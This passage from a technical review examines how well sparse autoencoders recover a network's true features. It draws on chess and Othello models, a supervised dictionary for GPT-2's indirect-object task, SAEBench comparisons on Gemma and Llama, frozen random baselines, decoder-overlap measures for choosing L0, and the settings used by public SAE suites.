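Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained network, so researchers can't demonstrate a reversal in the strict sense there. They can get closest with networks whose task determines some of the concepts the network needs to represent.

### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small transformers that predict the next move in a written record of a chess or Othello game. The transformers never see a board, but a linear probe (a classifier trained on labelled activations) can recover almost every piece's position, so they very probably keep track of the board. This gives a list of concepts to look for, with 768 properties for chess (one for each of 12 piece types on each of 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

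They trained more than 500 SAEs per game and scored them in two ways. The first score, coverage, is similar to latent F1 but starts from the concepts. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, it takes the latent that detects $g$ best, and averages over properties:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\text{latent } i,\, g) .$$

The second score, board reconstruction, accepts latents that detect a property only some of the time. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues found all latents that indicate some property with a precision of at least 95%. On another 1,000 games, they marked a property as present whenever one of its latents fired, and computed the F1 of the resulting board. The best scores were:

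| | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(Another table in the paper lists lower best scores for the chess board, 0.41 and 0.67, and doesn't explain the difference.)

Coverage is much lower than board reconstruction because many latents represent configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose a quarter of the positions with the knight on f3 also have the pawn on e4. As a detector of the knight, this latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Several such latents together can still reveal the knight in most positions. If the network represents each piece separately, these latents are composites like those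 SAEs learn on synthetic data.

Karvonen and colleagues made the usual comparison by plotting L0 against loss recovered, which measures how well the network still predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. If the prediction loss is normally 1, rises to 5 when the activation is set to zero, and is 1.2 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is $(5-1.2)/(5-1) = 95\%$. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on this plot, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. If the board properties are the true features, SAEs can tie on this plot and still differ in how well they recover those features. The difference is unlikely to be noise, because the two sizes formed separate parallel lines across many ordinary SAEs. However, some of it may arise simply because a larger SAE has more latents from which to pick the best detector.

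Results from chess also offer weak evidence that better reconstruction can go with worse feature recovery. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, recovered more loss than ordinary SAEs trained with p-annealing, which gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. But *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, the first author's post on the study, reports that SAEs trained with p-annealing typically had the best coverage. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and shown in scatter plots.

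Overall, coverage and board reconstruction were both highest around the elbow of the usual plot of reconstruction against L0, where adding active latents stops improving reconstruction much. The plot therefore helped in choosing L0 for these games, but not in choosing width. Recovery in the 50-feature experiments was also best near the L0 at which reconstruction became almost perfect.

In a master's thesis, Zhang (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on a network that plays Othello on a 6×6 board, and fitted decision trees to test how well combinations of game properties account for each latent. The network's accuracy stayed above 99% with the SAEs in place at every layer, but the share of latents with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last. Each layer has its own activations and may have its own features, so this result doesn't compare SAEs trained on the same data.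 It does show that SAEs can preserve nearly all of a network's accuracy and still have latents that game concepts describe poorly.

### A supervised dictionary for one task

On synthetic data, the ground-truth SAE shows what a correct dictionary could achieve. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a rough equivalent for GPT-2 Small on a single task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier researchers had found that the model does this using three attributes of the prompt: the name of the indirect object, the name of the repeated subject, and which of the two comes first.

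The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. For example, the direction for "Mary" as indirect object is the average activation $a$ over prompts with that property, minus the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a] .$$

Any activation on the task is approximately the overall average plus three such directions, so the dictionary's L0 is 3. Changing the indirect object means subtracting the direction for the old name and adding the direction for the new one.

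Makelov and colleagues tested whether SAEs allow edits as clean as those made with the supervised dictionary. To change a name, they removed one latent and added another, then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it would with the activation from a prompt containing the new name. Ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on prompts from the task, reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve most of the model's performance. But edits with their latents worked much less well than edits with the supervised dictionary. This is a shortfall, because the SAEs reconstructed well with latents that don't separate the attributes. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary.

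In an extreme case, an SAE could reconstruct activations well but fail at editing. With 216 names, the task has about 93,000 combinations of the three attributes. An SAE with one latent per combination would reconstruct every prompt's activation at an L0 of 1, so it would beat the supervised dictionary on a sparsity–reconstruction plot. But changing one name would require replacing the entire activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. None of their SAEs was nearly wide enough to learn a latent for every combination.

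In their 2024 study, Makelov and colleagues also tried the method on two further tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has to continue a year with a later one. Swapping two latents gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, against 38% without an edit. The second task used a small model trained on children's stories. TopK SAEs trained on that model's general training data could not match the supervised edits, even with eight latents changed. On the main task, too, the good results came from SAEs trained on that task alone, and SAEs trained on web text did worse. Karvonen and colleagues objected that supervised dictionaries require too much knowledge of a model's computations to build at scale.

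### Hidden names and split attributes

The same study found two ways in which SAEs missed the task's attributes. One is what Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. In one attention head, the activations contain the names of both the indirect object and the subject, and both affect the model's prediction. Across a wide range of widths and penalties, the SAEs found latents for up to 85% of the indirect objects but never for more than about 10% of the subjects. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer, which suggested that the stronger attribute was hiding the weaker one. Subtracting part of these directions from the activations led the SAEs to find more of the subjects, which showed that strength contributed to the occlusion.

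Occlusion also occurred with synthetic activations, each the sum of one random direction from a group of longer vectors and one from a group of shorter vectors. SAEs found the longer directions more easily, but the difference disappeared when the F1 threshold for matching a latent to a direction was lowered from 0.9. Squared error explains the difference, because omitting a feature of strength $c$ adds $c^2$ to the error.

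In the second failure, the SAEs split the attribute for which name comes first into ten or more latents with no clear meaning, although it has only two values. For a toy version, Makelov and colleagues drew points from two clouds in 100 dimensions. The centres lie at distance 2 from the origin in opposite directions, and every coordinate has noise of variance 1. They compared an SAE with one latent per cloud to an SAE with 1,000 latents along random samples from the data. The 1,000-latent SAE had the lower training loss at every L1 coefficient for which the two-latent SAE still fired on more than a few per cent of inputs.

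The noise makes this less surprising. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 100 is noise, and the two correct latents can explain at most about 5% of the total. The other SAE can use its many latents to fit the noise, as in the theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues. But the comparison uses the sum of squared error and the L1 penalty, so it doesn't show which SAE would reconstruct better at the same L0.

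### Comparing designs on Gemma-2-2B

For ordinary language models, the main collection of tests comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. Most of the tests check whether an SAE's latents separate concepts that people have chosen, such as professions or programming languages. Bussmann and colleagues used them to compare Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs on Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had the same training data, and the Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results included:

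| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The last two rows come from a spelling test. A probe finds the direction in the model's activations that encodes a word's first letter. The absorption rate measures how often the latents for that letter fail to fire and a latent for a specific word fires instead.

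Matryoshka training is designed to prevent this, so the spelling test favours it. Two other tests are less tied to its design. In one, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions on data where profession and gender are correlated, then switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier becomes more accurate. In the other, they switch off the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class becomes less accurate. Matryoshka SAEs clearly did best on both. They also beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 on sparse probing, which tests whether a concept can be detected from a few latents.

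This result resembles a reversal, but with test scores in place of recovery of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ordering of the two designs on their synthetic benchmark, but Korznikov and colleagues did not. The clarity of the reversal depends on the measure of fidelity. At higher L0, Gemma predicted text about equally well with either design's reconstructions, so the two designs would be nearly tied on loss recovered.

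Width produced a similar conflict. Wider SAEs generally have a lower training loss, but when Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, most designs other than Matryoshka often did worse on the tests as width increased. Matryoshka SAEs mostly improved or held steady, and *SAEBench* also reports that their advantage in separating concepts grows with size. In the board games, greater width helped even ordinary SAEs, perhaps because the features of a board position form fewer hierarchies than those of language, so fewer of them can be absorbed.

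There is less evidence on matching pursuit. It produced the clearest reversal on the large synthetic benchmark, but Bussmann and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so their results can't show whether the same reversal appears on Gemma.

The evidence on low L0 is mixed. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sweeps on language models, sparse probing worked best at an intermediate L0 and got worse when fewer latents were active, as the synthetic experiments would suggest. But among Makelov and colleagues' SAEs trained on web text, those with a lower L0 generally did better on the name task, even though their reconstructions preserved less of the model's general performance. These results don't necessarily conflict, because each of Makelov and colleagues' SAEs covered a single 64-dimensional attention head rather than a whole layer. A few active latents may be about right for a head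 that carries only a few attributes.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Good scores on such tests would be weak evidence of recovery if SAEs that had barely learned any features could get them too. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: every latent keeps its random decoder direction, and training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
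- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the pattern to which each latent responds stays random, while training adjusts its threshold and decoder direction.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents on Gemma and 131,072 on Llama. To measure interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each latent from examples, and a second model use the description to predict which of 100 text passages activate the latent. To test editing, they altered latents to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checked whether other facts stayed the same.

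Their headline comparison on Gemma, at an L0 of 160, gives 0.79 for a baseline against 0.85 for the fully trained SAE on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures take the best baseline for each test. No single baseline did so well throughout, as the BatchTopK results for layer 12 show:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
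|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so with one latent the frozen decoder achieved nearly nine-tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over chance, a high share for an SAE with random directions. But Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is too strong for the full set of results. With three seeds per setting, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. It was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, so this much-criticised reconstruction score distinguished fully trained SAEs from those with frozen decoders more reliably than the other two measures did.

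Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity is reliable within one design but can mislead across designs. Soft-frozen BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE. They would therefore rank about equally on a sparsity–reconstruction plot, even though the soft-frozen SAEs had largely random directions and the ReLU SAE's directions were free to fit the data.

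On Llama, the best BatchTopK baseline had an explained variance of 0.70, against 0.81 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.75 against 0.77 on probing and 0.52 against 0.53 on editing. But the editing score is barely useful for distinguishing good SAEs from bad ones on Llama. One JumpReLU baseline with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance still scored 0.49. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. Even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.03 above that.

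### What the frozen baselines can establish

The baselines show that a latent can pass these tests without having the right decoder direction. They don't show that fully trained SAEs have the wrong directions, since an insensitive test would give a dictionary similar scores whether or not it had recovered the true features.

Sparse probing and the interpretability score depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Training could adjust the encoder in both decoder baselines, so their latents may fire on real concepts even though they point in random directions. On synthetic data, such an SAE could have a poor MCC and a good F1. The frozen-encoder baseline is a stricter test of firing. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, but it scored well above chance on sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random latents,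 some will correlate with any given concept by luck.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has practically no chance of starting within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of a given feature. But a latent that starts perpendicular to the feature can move towards it until their similarity is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6 ,$$

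which is far more than the 0.02 or so typical of random directions. Such a latent could hold a substantial part of a real feature. Tightening the limit reduces this room, and the scores fell only slowly:

| Minimum similarity with the start | Highest similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
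| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The slow decline supports their view that these tests are poor at detecting wrong directions, though some learning is still possible even in the last row.

SAEs with random decoders may be less likely to pass a more specific test. When Makelov and colleagues also froze an SAE's decoder at its random starting point, edits on the name task worked significantly worse. Their SAEs were much smaller, though, which left less room for chance matches, and each edit could swap only two latents.

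### Human concepts in place of true features

All these studies use concepts that people chose, which the network may not represent. For example, Karvonen and colleagues looked for latents that detect a fork, where one chess piece attacks two others. The best latent had an F1 of 0.38, but even a linear probe reached only 0.68, so the network may have no clear feature for forks that an SAE could find.

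High scores can mislead as well. An SAE trained on a chess network with random weights had a latent that detected whether the player to move still had a queen, with an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the trained network. Apparently, the text of the game is enough to predict this without any learned feature. The choice of concepts can also determine the result. Counting pieces on their starting squares raised the board reconstruction score of an SAE on the chess network's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, because the length of the game so far is enough to guess which pieces have yet to move.

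A network may also use different concepts from the researcher's. The post on the board-game study points out that chess experts remember realistic configurations better than random placements, and that a network might likewise encode patterns of pieces. A faithful SAE would then have coverage well below 1, even though its latents for configurations were correct. Makelov and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing attributes that earlier experiments had shown to affect the model's output. They also tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third name, which seems just as natural, but this approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Few concepts in the broader language-model tests have been checked this way.

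The agreement with the synthetic experiments is therefore only suggestive. Matryoshka SAEs may capture Gemma's own features better than BatchTopK SAEs do, or they may just be better at capturing the concepts people thought to test.

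## Choosing a language-model autoencoder when the true features are unknown

Someone who trains an SAE on a language model must choose a design, width and L0 without a list of true features to check the result against. Researchers have proposed several checks besides the sparsity–reconstruction plot and tried some of them on synthetic data.

### Overlap between decoder directions

If an SAE mixes one frequent feature into many latents, those latents all contain a piece of the same direction, so they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions $w_i$:

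$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)| .$$

Calculating $c_{\text{dec}}$ requires only the trained SAE. In the first example with two features and two latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the ground-truth dictionary A, 0.6 for B and 0.89 for C. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ therefore gives the correct one, whereas choosing by mean squared error gives B.

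Their Theorem G.1 gives a general reason. Let $f_1, \dots, f_h$ and $g$ be perpendicular features of unit length. One SAE has the latents $f_i$, and the other mixes some of $g$ into them:

$$w_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i\, g .$$

The $f$ parts of two different latents are perpendicular, so their similarity comes only from the shared part and equals $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. The first SAE therefore has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of 0, while the second has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ above 0 if at least two latents contain $g$. Positive and negative mixing both increase $c_{\text{dec}}$ because the formula takes absolute values.

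True features in superposition also overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that systematic mixing typically outweighs this background overlap, but that depends on how strong the mixing is. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained the same extra feature with $\gamma = 0.2$, the average would rise to about 0.04. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it would rise only to about 0.018, which would be easy to miss.

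$c_{\text{dec}}$ also depends on how many latents are affected. If a tenth of the latents contain $g$, only 1% of pairs share it. So $c_{\text{dec}}$ should rise steeply when L0 is too low, because nearly every latent then mixes features, and more gently when L0 is too high and many latents stay correct.

The theorem compares two hand-built dictionaries, so it doesn't show that the dictionary with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ is the right one. Rotating a whole dictionary changes its directions but leaves $c_{\text{dec}}$ unchanged. An SAE with a frozen random decoder would score about 0.017 on Gemma, which looks excellent, and one whose 32,768 latents were copies of 2,304 perpendicular directions would score 0.0004. The measure is therefore useful for comparing SAEs of the same design and width at different L0 values, but not for ranking designs.

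Choosing the SAE with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a language model stores related concepts, such as the days of the week, in overlapping directions, the directions in a correct dictionary must overlap too, and the SAE with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ could be one that misses some of those concepts. In the toy models, where the assumption roughly holds, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at about the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

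### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

To test whether the same pattern appears in language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They used 500 million tokens per SAE and three seeds per L0. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, where it reached its minimum.

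They therefore look for the elbow, the point just before the sharp rise. On both models this was near an L0 of 200, where sparse probing on more than 100 tasks also worked best.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were each trained on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma. The lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At much higher L0, JumpReLU SAEs did far better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold while all BatchTopK latents share one.

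A second measurement fits this explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected inputs onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. They expected most projections to lie near zero if the latents mix little. The projections spread widely at L0s of 10 and 2,000 but much less at 200. At 750, the peak around zero was narrower than at 200, but a separate hump of strong projections appeared. They suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, an SAE with a single threshold may have no L0 that suits all its latents.

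Most public SAEs have an L0 well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of those listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, had an L0 below 100.

They treat $c_{\text{dec}}$ as one signal among several, more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. It is most useful when there are no labelled concepts to probe for, as with models of biology or chemistry. They studied only a few layers, so the elbow may lie elsewhere in other layers and models.

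The sweep also takes a lot of compute. In a later study on the same Gemma model, training an SAE of this width on 300 million tokens took about three hours on one high-end GPU. At that speed, training on 500 million tokens with ten L0 values and three seeds each would take roughly 150 GPU-hours for a single layer.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid the sweep by adjusting L0 during training. Their procedure starts with a high L0, estimates every 100 steps whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ is rising or falling, and gently lowers L0 where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is flat. It worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ changes slowly after L0 changes and the procedure easily overshoots. Comparing description lengths doesn't avoid the problem either, because it requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, which SAEs of the same width don't have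 at different L0 values.

### An audit of the benchmark tests

The evidence for an L0 of 200 rests partly on sparse probing, so it matters whether sparse probing tracks recovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin tested this for sparse probing and two other SAEBench measures, using synthetic versions with planted features in place of human concepts. The test used 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on the SynthSAEBench data, from five designs at seven L0 values between 15 and 45. The sparse probes had to detect either single features or combinations of them. The other two measures involve switching latents off. Targeted probe perturbation does this for one class, and spurious correlation removal does it for an unwanted attribute that is correlated with the target.

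Chanin then ranked the trained SAEs by each test and compared these rankings with those by MCC and F1. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order.

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
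| | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing performed best, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

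Spurious correlation removal with ten latents gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though the test otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. The perfect SAE's directions and activations are those of the first 4,096 planted features. A likely reason for its low score, which Chanin doesn't discuss, is that a perfect SAE has a single latent for a single unwanted feature, so switching off ten latents also removes nine unrelated ones. With 500 latents the damage would be far greater, which would also explain the negative correlation there. The test's correlation with MCC also depends heavily on the data. With ten latents, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variants of the benchmark, each with only five trained SAEs.

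Chanin advises against both tests that switch latents off. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell during training, as if training made an SAE worse. This weakens the earlier evidence for Matryoshka SAEs on language models, because Bussmann and colleagues found them clearly best on these two tests, among others. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing is unaffected.

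The audit also affects how to interpret the Gemma and Llama sweeps. When L0 rose from 15 to 45 on the synthetic data, MCC stayed level or rose slightly for each design. F1 fell steadily for four of the five designs, and for Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at an L0 of 25 to 30. A sparse probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often has little effect on the probe's performance. The probing peak near an L0 of 200 is therefore evidence of good directions, but an SAE whose latents serve directly as detectors might need a lower L0.

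In the audit, Chanin recommends reporting mean squared error and explained variance by default and rates their validity as "high" in a summary table, but gives no correlation between either measure and MCC or F1 in the main text or appendices. The rating is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on the same benchmark, where matching pursuit reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly.

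Explained variance rises with L0, and MCC tends to as well, so the two could correlate highly over all 35 SAEs and still rank the designs differently at each L0. The published correlations for sparse probing also combine all L0 values, so they may partly reflect L0.

Chanin showed that reconstruction scores have little noise. Mean squared error differed between four SAEs on Gemma, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, by 14 times as much as it fluctuated between checkpoints. The same ratio was between 5 and 7 for the best version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, and 1.8 for the automated interpretability score.

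In a second comparison, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The variants' order by mean squared error was the same for every seed, with the lowest error for the variant that used the fewest nested prefixes per training step. Nested prefixes are meant to prevent absorption but worsen reconstruction somewhat, so this order may not reflect feature quality. On sparse probing with one latent, using the standard five datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed.

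Chanin also estimated how large a difference between two SAEs has to be to count as meaningful when each has a single score. For sparse probing, the threshold is 0.008 with five latents on 113 datasets and 0.035 with one latent on the standard datasets.

Sparse probing also fails to detect wrong decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public Gemma SAE, so that every latent fired as before but added the wrong direction. Accuracy on the standard probing datasets went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but the score on RAVEL, an editing test, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Like the frozen baselines, this SAE shows that a good probing score is evidence about the encoder only.

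### Agreement between training runs

Another check is to train the same SAE again with a different random seed. If both runs recovered the true features, they should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this for an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between seeds (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

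If two matched latents are meant to represent the same feature, disagreement between them limits how well both can recover it. The angle between them is at most the sum of their angles to the feature, so at least one is off by half that angle or more. For example, if their cosine similarity is 0.7, they are about 46 degrees apart, so at least one is about 23 degrees or more from the feature and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.92 with it.

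The argument assumes that two runs would learn the same features if all their latents were correct. But if the layer had about 440,000 equally useful features and each run learned a random 131,000 of them, the runs would share only about 30% even if every latent were correct. Feature frequencies vary so much that random selection is unlikely, but it could explain some of the disagreement. Disagreement of this kind matters less to someone who wants correct latents than to someone who wants a complete list of features.

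Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that the SAEs recovered the true features. The hedged latent from the parent-and-child example is the single best solution for its data, so every successful run would learn the same wrong latent. An SAE with too low an L0 could likewise mix the same correlated features in every run.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which two runs must agree. Both SAEs need a low reconstruction error on practically every input, and their latents must not overlap too much. More precisely, for any activations $z$ of the latents that fire on either of two inputs, the reconstruction $Dz$ has to have nearly the same length as $z$:

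$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2 .$$

For two latents, $\delta$ is their absolute cosine similarity. If the data also meets certain conditions on its variety, the directions and activations of the two SAEs agree up to order and sign, with a remaining difference that shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. One of the two can be the ground-truth SAE, so the theorem also guarantees recovery if that SAE meets the conditions.

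Hierarchical features, however, don't meet one of its conditions, which is that for every latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. Two inputs that share a child feature always share its parent as well.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK design in three steps. They allowed latents to have negative activations, added a penalty on overlap, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its code over five iterations. All SAEs had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. Agreement in the table is the average cosine similarity between matched decoder directions from different runs. The last column is the number of latents active in both of two runs divided by the number active in at least one.

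| SAE | Error, synthetic | Agreement, synthetic | Error, Pythia-160M | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Same latents active, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

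On synthetic data, the SAE with the lowest error had the highest agreement, though half of the planted strengths were negative, which put ordinary TopK at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. The result on the image model DINOv2 was similar.

This resembles a reversal on a real network, except that it measures agreement between dictionaries instead of recovery of the true features. The measure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of concepts, but the evidence is indirect because a dictionary can be stable and wrong. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that the more powerful encoder can use many different dictionaries when many features have no latent, as matching pursuit seems to do on SynthSAEBench.

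### Reproducibility as data grow

Reconstruction is also a poor guide to how long an SAE needs to train. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Gemma-2-2B, the share developed as follows:

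| Tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE's did, yet more than four-fifths of the BatchTopK latents had no close match. If training had stopped when reconstruction levelled off, most directions would still have been changing.

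Even these figures may be too favourable. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values, and SAEs with independent starting values would probably agree less.

More data helps only if there is a single solution to converge to. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a run on a fixed fraction of the data and a run on all of it approach the same features as the data grow, provided that training finds the optimum and every optimal SAE has the same features. Even then, those features may not be the true ones. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Different runs may therefore find the same subspace but learn different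 directions within it.

### What recent public suites do

Most researchers download SAEs instead of training them, so the choices that developers of public suites make matter more than any individual sweep. The L0 values below for the two older suites, *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*, are measurements from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Those for the other two suites are the values their developers set.

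| Suite | Language models | Design | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | 38, 76 and 118 in three SAEs |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 29 to 35 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK | 50 or 100 |

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they focused on JumpReLU partly because earlier work had shown it to be "a slight Pareto improvement" over other designs. In this literature, that usually means better reconstruction at the same sparsity, so this measure still influenced their choice. But they also used Matryoshka training, which tends to make reconstruction slightly worse, so it wasn't their only criterion.

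For L0, they set targets of 10 and 100 on every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 on four selected layers. To reach a target $L_0^\star$, they used the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(L_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2 .$$

A penalty that targets an L0 of 100 is the same size at 90 as at 110, so it pulls L0 towards the target from both sides. JumpReLU SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty settled near the true L0 in the 50-feature model, but training with a penalty that targets a chosen L0 probably wouldn't correct a wrong choice.

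The L0 targets are also the same for SAEs with 16,000 and with 256,000 latents, although a wider SAE should generally have a higher L0. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends widths of 64,000 or 256,000 and sorts the SAEs into small, medium and large L0, where large means 60 to 150. Even the large band is below the elbow that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on Gemma 2. This is a reason to try the large band first when individual latents matter, but it doesn't show that the targets are wrong, because nobody has published a comparable sweep for Gemma 3.

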